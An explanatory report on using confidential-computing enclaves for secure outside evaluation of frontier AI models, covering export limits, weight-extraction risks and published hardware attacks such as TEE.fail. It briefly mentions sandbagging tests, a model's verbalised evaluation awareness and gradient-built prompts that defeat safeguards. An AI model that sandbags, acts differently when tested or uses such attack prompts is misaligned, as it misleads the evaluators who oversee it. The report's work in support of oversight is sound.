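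New hardware standards should eventually remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards join the encrypted environment directly. Schambach and colleagues note that Intel and AMD already have versions, TDX Connect and SEV-TIO, but that NVIDIA's GPUs do not yet support them.

### Other companies' chips

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to bring an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that does a model's arithmetic, into an enclave. The safer way is to build the protection into the accelerator, which receives encrypted weights and prompts, decrypts them in its private memory and encrypts the answers before they leave. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors can do this.

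The decryption key can stay inside such an accelerator, in which case the CPU only passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, the CPU can have its own enclave, where it decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator. A tool like vllm-lens needs the second arrangement because its Python code runs on the CPU and reads the activations there. For white-box research, a developer therefore also has to trust the CPU's enclave.

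If an accelerator lacks built-in protection, engineers can attach it to an enclave on the CPU and stop other software from reaching it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is "not airtight" because data travels unencrypted between the two chips. They add that the accelerator would still need some protections of its own, including memory encryption and a way to disable debugging.

Several developers also use chips from companies other than NVIDIA. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an explainer by the blogger elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. According to public documents, neither TPUs nor Trainium chips have on-chip memory encryption. A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. AMD's Instinct GPUs can join an enclave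 through the CPU but have no enclave of their own.

Google already combines TPUs with AMD's CPU enclaves in Private AI Compute. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open alternative, points out that Google also controls the attestation for the TPUs. That might satisfy Google as the owner of the weights, but an outside evaluator who wanted to hide her questions from Google would have to trust Google's claims about the hardware.

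The other option is to move the model to NVIDIA chips, as Google did for the Gemini pilot. Converting a developer's largest model takes much more work than converting a small one, especially if the large model's software depends heavily on another chip. The converted model may also behave slightly differently from the one customers use.

### Debugging without seeing inside

Enclaves disable ordinary debugging tools because anyone who could pause the program and read its memory could read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list breakpoints, traces and performance counters among the disabled features. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler ran in confidential mode but could not record what the GPU was doing. One standard timing function sometimes returned negative durations.

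They worked around this by timing runs from the CPU and using a GPU clock that still worked. An evaluator could also write and debug her code on an open model outside the enclave, though that wouldn't help with a fault that appears only in confidential mode. In an early test by Asad and Grunseid, encryption appeared to add 16% overhead when the true figure was about 2%, because an earlier job had left the GPU in a bad state. They then began restarting the machine between runs. Verma and Drean mostly ran each configuration once, so a similar fault could have affected some of their results.

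### Fine-tuning and large interpretability runs

*Confidential Inference Systems* leaves fine-tuning and interpretability research out of its scope. Its rules would also exclude vllm-lens, because they let the program in the enclave use the weights and prompts only in ways that inference strictly requires. A research enclave needs a more permissive program, which the developer would have to review more carefully.

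Fine-tuning works in an enclave, at least on medium-sized models. Verma and Drean trained Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. Encryption reduced training speed by 21% when they updated all the weights and by 30% when they used LoRA, a less demanding method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. LoRA slowed more because it does less arithmetic for each exchange between chips. Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of only 10 to 13% when training two models of about 40 billion parameters, although a lower-precision method slowed more.

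The UK institute also used Llama 3.3 70B in the final game of its sandbagging contest. Fine-tuning there needed only one training example, so a 30% slowdown would hardly matter. An evaluator could probably repeat that test on a closed model of similar size if the developer allowed fine-tuning in the enclave.

Memory is the main obstacle to training larger models. Updating all the weights with a common training method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or nearly 12,000 GB for GLM-5.1. That would take six servers with eight B300s each, connected by the network links that nobody has measured in confidential mode. LoRA needs little more memory than the model itself, so it is the realistic choice. Verma and Drean mention that the company Workshop Labs trained Kimi K2-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, in a Hopper enclave, but they give no timings.

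Some interpretability research needs activations from a very large body of text. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, one layer's activations for a billion tokens would take up about 16,000 GB at two bytes per number. Moving them from one GPU to its CPU at an encrypted transfer speed of 10 GB per second would take 27 minutes. Activations from all 80 layers would take up 1.3 million GB. Moving them would take 36 hours, compared with about seven at normal transfer speeds, so the run would be slower but still possible. The facility would also need secure storage for more than a petabyte of activations, since an enclave's memory doesn't survive a shutdown.

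## What researchers may take out of the enclave

The activations from a large interpretability run can stay encrypted inside the facility for as long as somebody pays for the storage, but researchers need to take their findings out. Everything they take out comes from running the model, so it carries some information about the model. Encryption can't keep that information from them because they have to be able to read what they take out.

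OpenMined wrote in its announcement of a November 2026 event on AI audits that confidential computing "dissolves the trade-off" between scrutiny and security, since only "bounded, signed results" come out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, lists remaining trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency. A very tight bound on results rules out some kinds of research, while a bound loose enough for all of them would let someone extract the weights over time.

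### Eight kinds of export

The export sizes are for a hypothetical model with 744 billion parameters, the same number as GLM-5.1, stored at one byte each. It has 80 layers, and each layer represents a token as 6,144 two-byte numbers. The table ranks what a researcher might ask to take out, from least to most risky for the developer. The ranking is a judgement, and it assumes that each file contains only what is listed on its label.

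| Export | Size | What it could reveal | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail verdict | 1 bit | One fact, which the test's author picks | Any finding at all |
| Aggregate scores | A few KB | The number of layers, if each has its own score | Error rates and comparisons between models |
| Trained probe | 12 KB | The width of the layers | Checks of the probe by another team |
| Transcripts | About 4 bytes per token | Dangerous instructions, material for an imitation | Checking the grading, noticing behaviour nobody scored |
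| Token probabilities | 300 KB per token for a vocabulary of 150,000 | Vocabulary size, better material for an imitation, small parts of the model | Precise measurement of rare answers |
| Fine-tuned adapter | About 126 MB | The shapes of the layers, a way to strip safeguards from stolen weights | Very little, if the facility can store it |
| Activations | About 1 MB per token | Architecture, detailed material for an imitation, evidence about the weights | Open-ended exploration on the researcher's own machines |
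| Gradients | From 12 KB per token to 1,488 GB | The same as activations, plus attacks on the public model | Developing new attack methods outside |

Even a pass-or-fail verdict can reveal something the developer wants to hide. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to establish exactly how many layers a model has, if it has no more than 128. Yet readers learn very little from a verdict, because they can't tell from "pass" whether the model misbehaved in 1% of the tests or only just stayed under the limit.

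Many important safety findings are just rates, so researchers can report them by taking out only scores. The four percentages in Apollo Research's account of the o3 experiment take up a few bytes. But a chart of a probe's accuracy at each layer has one point per layer, so it reveals how many layers the model has. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. A researcher could hide the number of layers by giving each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth and always plotting 20 points.

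Unless evaluators can take out transcripts, as AVERI did, they have to rely on an automatic grader they can't check. But some transcripts may contain instructions for a weapon, especially if the test was a good one. A rival could also use them to train a cheaper model to copy the original's answers. The developer already sells answers through its API, so only the risk the enclave adds should count against it. Ordinary answers add almost none, but answers from a version trained without refusals add more, as do the raw reasoning traces that developers often hide from customers.

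Charnock and colleagues value token probabilities because they reduce the variance of results. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer to a question 60% of the time. An evaluator would need about 370 answers to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, but she can get it from the token probability in a single pass. However, published research has shown that outsiders can recover small parts of some commercial models from API outputs alone, and an evaluator rarely needs the probability of every token. For a multiple-choice test on a model with a 150,000-token vocabulary, she could take out the probabilities of the four options and leave the rest inside.

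A fine-tuned adapter, the small set of added weights that LoRA trains, does nothing without the model it belongs to. An adapter that adds two 6,144-by-16 matrices at four places in every layer can have about 63 million numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether some are stolen weights. The researcher has little reason to take the adapter out, since she can leave it in encrypted storage and load it next time.

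Gradients with respect to the input take 12 KB per token, and researchers use them to compute prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Gradients with respect to the weights contain one number per weight. At two bytes per number, a full set is twice the size of the model, which stores each weight in one byte. A researcher can use both kinds inside the enclave and export only the finished attack prompt. The prompt is only a few hundred bytes long, but it may be the most dangerous data in the project because it might also work on the version of the model that customers use.

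### Leaving the data behind

A probing study shows how much a researcher can leave in the enclave. Suppose she runs 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each through the imaginary model.

| What she takes out | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers | 98 GB |
| Activations from one layer | 1.2 GB |
| One layer, averaged over each prompt | 12 MB |
| The trained probe | 12 KB |
| One score per prompt, from 0 to 100 | Under 1 KB |

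The last row is about a hundred million times smaller than the first, and it contains the answer she wanted, as long as she knew beforehand what to look for. The output of exploratory research is harder to shrink. A researcher who suspects that a model has an odd internal mechanism, but doesn't know where, needs to explore the activations. She could do so on a screen connected to the enclave, as ONS researchers do with records they can't download. Information can still leave through the screen because someone could photograph it, which is one reason to keep phones out of the room.

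### The arithmetic of a volume cap

The obvious safeguard is a limit on volume. If the weights take up $W$ bytes and the facility lets out at most $c$ bytes a day, copying them takes at least

$$t=\frac{W}{c}\ \text{days}.$$

At a cap of 1 MB a day, stealing the imaginary model's weights would take 744,000 days, or about 2,000 years. Disguising the weights as other data wouldn't speed this up, because 1 MB of output can't carry more than 1 MB of information. Rounding each weight to half a byte would only cut the time to about a thousand years.

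Activations use up an allowance much faster. Each token produces $80\times 6{,}144\times 2=983{,}040$ bytes of activations, so about 760,000 tokens, roughly the length of War and Peace, produce activations that take up as much space as the weights. A cap low enough to make stealing the weights hopeless therefore makes exporting raw activations nearly hopeless too.

| Daily cap | Time to copy the weights | Plain text per day | Full activations per day |
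|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 2,000 years | 250,000 tokens | 1 token |
| 100 MB | 20 years | 25 million tokens | 100 tokens |
| 1 GB | 2 years | 250 million tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| 10 GB | 74 days | 2.5 billion tokens | 10,000 tokens |

Even a cap of 10 GB a day, which would let a thief take all the weights in less than three months, would let a researcher export the full activations of only ten 1,000-token prompts a day. A daily cap of 1 to 100 MB looks about right for protecting the weights, and it is more than enough for scores, probes and most transcripts.

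The cap has to apply to the whole facility, because a hundred colluding researchers with 1 MB each would cut the 2,000 years to 20. If a developer places copies of one model in several facilities, those facilities would need a shared count.

### What the cap doesn't measure

A cap treats all bytes alike, so it is too strict for some exports, such as activations. Activations do contain evidence about the weights, as Casper and colleagues warned, but 744 GB of them would be far less valuable than the same volume of weights. Many of the numbers would be redundant, and someone who had them could not run the model.

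The cap is far too lax for other exports. A full description of the model's architecture or a dangerous set of instructions would take up only a small fraction of 1 MB. The parts of Gemini's inference code that Google hid from the evaluators might well fit into a few days' allowance.

Training an imitation also takes much less data than the weights occupy. A rival might want 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each on one subject, such as chip design. That is 25 million tokens, or about 100 MB of text, which is 0.013% of the size of the weights. At 1 MB a day, getting the answers out would take 100 days. The resulting model would probably be worse than the original at most things, but it might be good enough at chip design to matter commercially. Buying the answers through the API would be easier, unless the enclave offered something the API didn't.

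A cap on how much data researchers can take out guarantees that they cannot copy the weights wholesale, but it does little to prevent smaller leaks. To catch those, someone has to review the content of the data.

### Pour Demain's exit

Pour Demain's design controls what researchers take out through a "governed egress pipeline", a controlled exit that "bounds extraction risk". *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* also analyses the risks that remain, so Pour Demain isn't claiming to prevent all extraction. Tlaie and Farrell had already proposed suitable controls in 2025: added noise, bandwidth limits, logs that nobody can alter, and rules for releasing results based on the recipient's role. OpenMined's description adds a signature. A working exit would also need agreed file formats and, for some exports, human reviewers.

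Here is how the scores from the probing study might pass through such an exit:

1. *Format.* Before the study, both sides agree that the result will be 1,000 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Software rejects anything else. Computers often store a score in 64 bits when seven would do, and the other 57 could carry stolen data.
2. *Aggregation.* If the researcher doesn't need every score, the software reduces them to ten averages, one for each type of prompt.
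3. *Noise.* The software adds a small random amount to each average.
4. *Budget.* It subtracts the size of the file from the project's allowance and the facility's.
5. *Log.* It records who asked for the file, which program produced it, how large it was and when the request came in.
6. *Review.* A person examines whatever the software can't clear by itself, much as SACRO leaves exceptions to a human checker.
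7. *Release.* The enclave signs the file, so the recipient can confirm that it came from the approved program and that nobody has changed it since.

Noise seems the least useful of these steps. Statistics offices add it to hide individuals, but a model's test scores don't describe individuals. Noise would scramble data hidden in the last digits, but rounding removes those digits more simply. Noise can also obscure rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 24% of 100 tests, chance alone makes that figure uncertain by about four percentage points, so another point of noise hardly matters. But if the true rate is 0.8%, as it was for the evaluation awareness that Claude Mythos Preview put into words, a point of noise would hide it. This would affect safety evaluators most, because they often look for rare behaviour. Researchers could also remove nine-tenths of the noise by repeating the same request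 100 times and averaging the answers, unless the software counted the repeats or gave the same answer each time.

The exit could also run on separate hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system for checking how others use their AI chips. The system separates the fast, complicated hardware from small, simple devices that handle security-critical jobs, including "information-gating". In an evaluation facility, such a device could sit between the enclave and the network and enforce the format and the budget. Its program could be short enough for both sides to read in full. As long as the device was the only way out, the budget would hold even if the enclave's much larger software had a flaw.

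Pour Demain's GLM-5.1 test included an access-control layer, but McCann-Sayles and Verma give no figures on how much data an attacker could smuggle past it. A tester could measure this without risking a real model by putting a file of random numbers in the enclave in place of the weights, inviting attackers to submit evaluation code, and counting how many of the numbers came out.

### Who reads the results first

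The developer's engineers are well suited to review exports because they know best which details are secret, but they would also see the findings before anyone else. If the export included transcripts, they would see the evaluator's test questions too, and the evaluation would no longer be double-blind.

A developer with a veto could block an embarrassing result on security grounds, or hold it until the product was on sale. Even a security reviewer acting in good faith has reason to be slow if her employer will blame her for a leak but not for a delay. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion, so an evaluator who complains about the delay may worry about not being invited back.

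The two OpenMined trials avoided the problem because the developer didn't review the results. Google could easily agree to let AVERI have Gemini's answers without seeing them itself, since it sells access to the same model. It's harder to imagine a developer letting an outside researcher take activations out of the enclave without examining them first.

One remedy is to review the code that produces the export instead of the export itself. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that all parties can inspect code down to the byte, a guarantee that human inspectors can't offer. The developer wouldn't need to read the evaluator's whole program. If the enclave lets out only ten whole numbers from 0 to 100, a run can disclose at most 70 bits, whatever the unread code does. The developer could accept that without seeing the numbers, provided it also limited the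 number of runs. Limiting the format works well for scores but not for transcripts, because a harmless paragraph and a dangerous one can have the same format.

Transcripts therefore need a human reader, who could work for someone other than the developer. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem*, another Pour Demain proposal, calls for accredited third parties to evaluate models and an oversight body to certify the auditors. The same body could certify people to review exports. These reviewers may not recognise a secret, because an engineer at a rival company might learn something from a detail that looks trivial to an outsider. The developer could give them a list of sensitive details, but the list would also need protection.

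A cheaper arrangement keeps the review inside the company but separates the people involved. Charnock and colleagues suggest segregated duties and a liaison to reduce leaks of proprietary information. For exports, this could mean that a small security team checks the files and may not discuss them with the people who built or sell the model. The evaluator would have to take the company's word that the team kept quiet, but she could rely on it less by removing the labels from her results. A reviewer looking for leaked weights doesn't need to know which of ten averages measures deception.

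None of these arrangements prevents delay, but a deadline could. The exit would release a file after, say, five working days unless the reviewer gave a reason from a list both sides had agreed on beforehand. The log would show how long each request had waited, and an outsider could check those times without reading the results.

Tlaie and Farrell's role-based release could make results harder for a developer to suppress. A regulator might receive the full file when the developer's reviewer does, while the public receives only the scores. The developer could then argue about publication but couldn't keep the finding from the regulator. *Attestable Audits* (2025) goes further and proposes sending signed benchmark results to a public registry. This is suitable for scores, but transcripts that explain how to make a weapon should not be published.

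RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts, some from leading AI companies, on a matrix that sets levels of access against security risks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, RUSI recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation, but that principle doesn't tell a reviewer whether to release a particular probe. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, there is still no shared operational definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards. Until there is one, each evaluator will have to negotiate export rules with each developer. They would do better to finish before the first test, while neither knows which results the rules will hold back.

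## What must be trusted in the hardware

Export limits protect a model's weights only if the approved exit is the only way out. Whether the enclave closes every other route depends on companies and people that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, divides the trusted computing base into the chip and firmware, which the manufacturer supplies, and the software that runs inside the enclave, which the user supplies. The cloud company often supplies some of this software too.

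If the hardware's protections fail, the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions can leak. The evaluator can also receive a false result, for instance if a different model produced the answers and a forged attestation hid the switch.

| Party | What its failure could expose | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Everything in the enclave, through a design flaw or a back door | Both, but mainly the developer |
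| Factory | The secret keys burned into the chips, or everything in the enclave if someone alters the circuits | Both, but mainly the developer |
| Firmware authors | Everything in the enclave, if an attacker can load altered firmware | Both |
| Holders of the signing keys | Any secret sent to a fake enclave that they have certified | The developer if the evaluator runs the fake, the evaluator if the developer does |
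| Attestation service | Any secret sent to a fake or outdated enclave that it has approved | Whoever relied on its verdict |
| Cloud operator | The enclave's memory, if the isolation has a flaw, and the truth of the result | Both, or only the evaluator if the developer is the operator |
| Anyone with physical access | The enclave's memory and the chip's signing keys | Whichever side doesn't control the building |

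The developer has more to fear from the chip's designer and factory than the outside evaluator does, because a chipmaker, or a government that could coerce one, would have more use for a leading model's weights than for the evaluator's test questions.

Outsiders can check very little of what chip designers and factories do. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), researchers had to piece together how NVIDIA's system works from scattered documents and their own experiments. Only one component, a driver module, had public source code, and for some others the researchers could offer only "well-reasoned speculations". Independent certification would help,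 but ANSSI notes that Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying secure products, has no profile for enclaves that run code remotely.

Firmware is easier to repair than silicon, but it often needs repair. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a flaw that Google found in how AMD's chips checked signatures on microcode, their lowest layer of software. An attacker could have used it to load malicious microcode underneath an enclave. In February, AMD (2026) published fixes for further flaws that its own staff and outside auditors had found in its server chips. One of these could have let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface. An attestation report includes the firmware version, so a developer or evaluator can refuse to use a machine that lacks the latest fixes.

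Signing keys are a more serious problem because a chip's identity depends on them. Anyone who has a chip's key or can certify a new one, including the manufacturer, can in principle produce valid reports about any software without having the chip, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a project for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

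A machine like the one in the Gemini pilot needs attestation from two services, one for Intel's processor and one for NVIDIA's GPU. Intel offers to combine them, which is convenient but makes both results depend on one service. Attestation can also fail on a sound machine. NVIDIA has warned that a built-in repair to a GPU's memory changes the GPU's fingerprint, so some older drivers reject it. This failure leaks no secrets, but an operator who gets used to false alarms may override a real one.

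Cloud operators usually supply the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine and the virtual security chip that records the later stages of start-up. ANSSI is particularly critical of this arrangement. It says that no current cloud service lets a customer audit the whole sequence, and that a rogue administrator could use the gaps to insert code. Consequential settings that the fingerprint doesn't cover can also cause problems, and Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized them in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave system.

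### The physical attacks of October 2025

That autumn, two research teams published three attacks against enclaves in server processors. All three relied on a small device inserted between the processor and its memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
| Enclaves affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
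| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Reported cost | Under €50 | Up to $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attacker could do | Read and change protected memory | Work out protected data | Work out protected data |
| Attestation | Intel's keys exposed | Intel's keys exposed | Intel's keys extracted and reports forged |

The devices used in the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Both attacks worked on older servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM affected all systems with DDR4 memory, especially those that run confidential workloads in public clouds.

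TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to AI models because it works on the current generation of chips, including the type of Intel enclave that Google used for the Gemini pilot. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

They extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, and could then sign attestation reports for any computer, whether or not it had an enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report with nonsensical fingerprints that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. On AMD's chips, the team extracted signing keys from a program running in a confidential virtual machine, despite a protection AMD had added after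 earlier attacks. Unmitigated Risk says they also extracted AMD's attestation keys, but they don't claim this in their own summary.

Breaking the CPU enclaves also undermined the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs. A GPU enclave needs a trustworthy enclave on the CPU beside it, as the researchers explained in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek. Once the CPU enclave was broken, Chuang and colleagues could present an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. They ran GPU programs without enclave protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

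A forged report is worse for a developer than an attack that reads memory bit by bit. It would lead the developer to release the decryption key for its weights to an ordinary server, whose owner could copy the whole file at once. A cap of 1 MB a day wouldn't help, because the server might not be running the software that enforces it.

The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays an estimate of three minutes, while the Ethereum forum post gives about 15. According to Schneier, the attacker must also compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system. That would be an obstacle for a cleaner or a visiting technician, but not for the machine's owner, who already controls the kernel.

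### "Out of scope"

The chipmakers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, from the fourth generation of its Xeon server chips to the Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. In an earlier reply to the WireTap and Battering RAM teams, Intel said its memory encryption gave limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, against an attacker with physical access, and noted that it had said so in 2021. It also recommended an optional integrity mode on newer chips against attacks like Battering RAM, and told users to check the physical security of the machines they rely on.

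AMD took the same position. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, and AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a group that included several of the Battering RAM researchers. NVIDIA had known about TEE.fail since June 2025 and was preparing a public statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

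AMD sometimes responds to attacks it considers out of scope. In December 2025, it released firmware updates as an extra precaution against another attack that requires physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory. They encrypt deterministically, so identical data can produce identical encrypted data, and an observer can learn from the repetition. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change this in existing chips. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version can protect up to 1 TB.

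The chipmakers' reply is consistent with their technical documents, but many customers have heard something different. ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running the work on one's own premises. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) blames exaggerated promises on companies that use enclaves. Chuang and colleagues write that manufacturers design server enclaves for data centres whose operator the customer trusts, while many customers buy them to avoid trusting the operator. A double-blind evaluation on the developer's machine also uses an enclave to avoid trusting the operator, who in this case is the developer.

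### Attacks without physical access

A 2026 attack is harder to set aside because it is the kind enclaves are supposed to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes "Fabricked", an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP from a paper for USENIX Security 2026. A malicious cloud host could use it to read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100% success rate, without physical access or running any code inside the victim's machine.

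SEV-SNP protected the virtual machine in the 2024 trial by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic. That trial used public files. If the weights and questions had been secret, a camera in the server room would not have shown an attack of this kind.

A malicious host can also attack an enclave in other ways. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announces fixes for a flaw that let such a host interfere with a program running in an enclave. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to research showing that a host could trace which parts of memory a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX was using. AMD considers such side channels known and outside the threat model for its own chips.

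Side channels can threaten model weights even when they reveal only how memory is used, not what it contains. Unmitigated Risk's timeline for 2024 includes HyperTheft, an attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory. ANSSI considers such leaks especially hard to defend against and says only new hardware can fully remove some of them.

### Whose building it is

If the enclave is on the evaluator's premises, the evaluator has physical access to it, which puts the developer's weights at risk. If it is on the developer's premises, the weights are as safe as before, but the developer could read the test questions or falsify the result. If it is in a third company's data centre, both sides must trust that company and its ability to keep the other side away from the machine.

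An evaluator whose questions leak can write new ones, at some expense, but a developer can't recall stolen weights. This favours keeping the enclave with the developer. However, a falsified result could lead a regulator to approve a dangerous model, which might do more harm than the theft of an ordinary one.

In the Gemini pilot, the machine was in Google's own cloud, so TEE.fail was one more way the evaluators' prompts could have been exposed. Even if the evaluators had been able to inspect every line of Google's software, they would still have had to trust Google not to tamper with the machine's memory.

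Guarding the enclave's machine is not enough, because a key stolen from one chip can be used to sign attestation reports for any computer. A dishonest evaluator could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use that key to pass off an unprotected machine as the enclave in a guarded data centre. The developer would see a genuine Intel signature. To prevent this, the developer has to know which chip signed the report and where that chip is.

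Chuang and colleagues mention two remedies that some blockchain projects are now introducing. One verifies that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility. The other is stricter and accepts only processors on a list of ones known to be in safe places. Intel says the owner of a group of machines can show which ones it controls by identifying their certificates. For a model evaluation, where one or two servers may be enough, keeping such a list should be easy. The list would make a key from somebody else's server useless, though it wouldn't stop people with access to a listed server.

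### One layer among several

ANSSI published its position on 1 October 2025, four weeks before TEE.fail. It concluded that confidential computing is "not secure enough" to protect data from a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who face that threat to choose a provider they trust or use dedicated machines in a building they control. ANSSI also says that people have regularly circumvented the protections in the ten years since the technology appeared.

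It still recommends that cloud customers switch on confidential virtual machines when they can, since these make it harder for other tenants to break in and for malware or careless staff to read memory. It calls this "defence-in-depth", a layer that improves security without having to be perfect.

Defenders of enclaves similarly say that an enclave should be used alongside guards, seals and contracts. These layers complement one another. Encryption stops an administrator from reading the memory with an ordinary command, so he has to open the machine or find a flaw. Cameras and seals make it likely that someone will notice him opening it, and a contract makes getting caught expensive. Gloria Z agrees that cameras and locked cages deter a rogue employee in normal cases.

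Guards employed by the developer will keep visitors away from the weights but let the developer's own engineers reach the machine. To protect her questions from those engineers, the evaluator needs a seal that she applied and can inspect, or a camera that sends its pictures to her. Contracts are also limited, because they deter only violations that someone can discover. Chuang and colleagues found that a dishonest operator of one blockchain system could steal its secrets and profit from them undetected.

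ANSSI's advice to choose a trustworthy provider is also less useful to an evaluator than to a company renting computers. A company that distrusts one cloud provider can go to another, but only one developer has the model the evaluator wants to test.

The layered approach seems good enough for a commercial safety benchmark. But an agency with classified questions, or a developer asked to place its best model in another country, may be dealing with a state that lawsuits wouldn't deter.

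### When the parties don't trust the same chipmaker

If American and Chinese institutes agreed to test each other's models, the Chinese side might suspect that the chips contain a back door, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on manufacturers based in one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty. She considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves for international agreements.

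Harack and colleagues start from an ideal that they call verifiable confidential computing. A country or company could prove that all its computations followed agreed rules, and nobody would learn anything else about them. They propose two ways to approximate it, both of which use cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It doesn't disclose the data, but its maker can later reveal them and prove that they are the same data as before. Applied to a model, the process would go like this:

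1. While the developer's data centre runs the model, the hardware makes commitments to the code and the weights.
2. The developer sends the real code and weights, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built, inspected and secured together.
3. The neutral data centre checks them against the commitments.
4. It runs the other side's secret tests and releases only the results.

One proposal uses the confidential computing features of existing AI chips to make the commitments. The other adds new devices to the network, which make commitments about all the traffic that passes through them. These devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the two sides could inspect them or jointly manufacture them in an older type of factory. A data centre could also use both methods, and anyone trying to cheat would then have to defeat two systems from different manufacturers.

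Either method could let evaluators check that they are testing the model customers use. In the Gemini pilot, they had to trust Google on this. If the servers that answer customers had made commitments to their weights, an evaluator could compare those commitments with the weights in the enclave.

The neutral data centre still needs powerful chips, and one side may distrust their maker. A back door would be less useful here, though, because a chip that collects secrets has to send them out, and both sides would watch every cable. Both would also inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously, which is meant to rule out attacks like TEE.fail.

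Several leading AI chips already have confidential computing, and commitments are a mature technique. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install the network devices in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features in AI chips would take years. But they say many questions remain about the difficulty and cost of using the network method at scale. The neutral data centre is further off, since their list of research tasks includes drawing up a roadmap towards one. They expect states could verify rules for computations in data centres after five years of serious effort, but not today.

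*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, describes another proposal, which would change the hardware around the AI chip. The proposed device, called a flexHEG, has two main parts. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and all its memory, and a second chip inside, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor has access to everything that goes in or out. It can encrypt data, sign statements about what the AI chip has done, and optionally block computations that break a set of rules.

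If someone tampers with a flexHEG's enclosure, the device wipes its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. It could also permanently disable the AI chip. The 2025 attacks all needed access to the connection between a processor and its memory, and a flexHEG addresses this weakness by putting that connection inside the sealed enclosure.

The design has to be open for both sides to trust it. Petrie and colleagues want the plans and source code of the guarantee processor to be public, and suggest that inspectors take some finished components apart to check that they match the plans. Their proposed uses of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) include double-blind evaluations. A flexHEG could also encrypt weights so that only certain other devices could decrypt them.

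In April 2025 this was a design with several unsolved technical problems. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but expected that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years. Early versions might combine existing confidential computing with a custom network card acting as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors would replace the sealed enclosure, and the server would wipe its memory if the sensors detected an intruder.

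The guarantee processor is closer to existing products than the enclosure is. Petrie and colleagues suggest building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for security chips, and Gloria Z notes that commercial products such as Chromebooks already use some open designs. But an open design doesn't determine who makes the keys. She thinks users will have to trust the manufacturer on this unless each chip's identity comes from tiny physical differences that nobody can copy.

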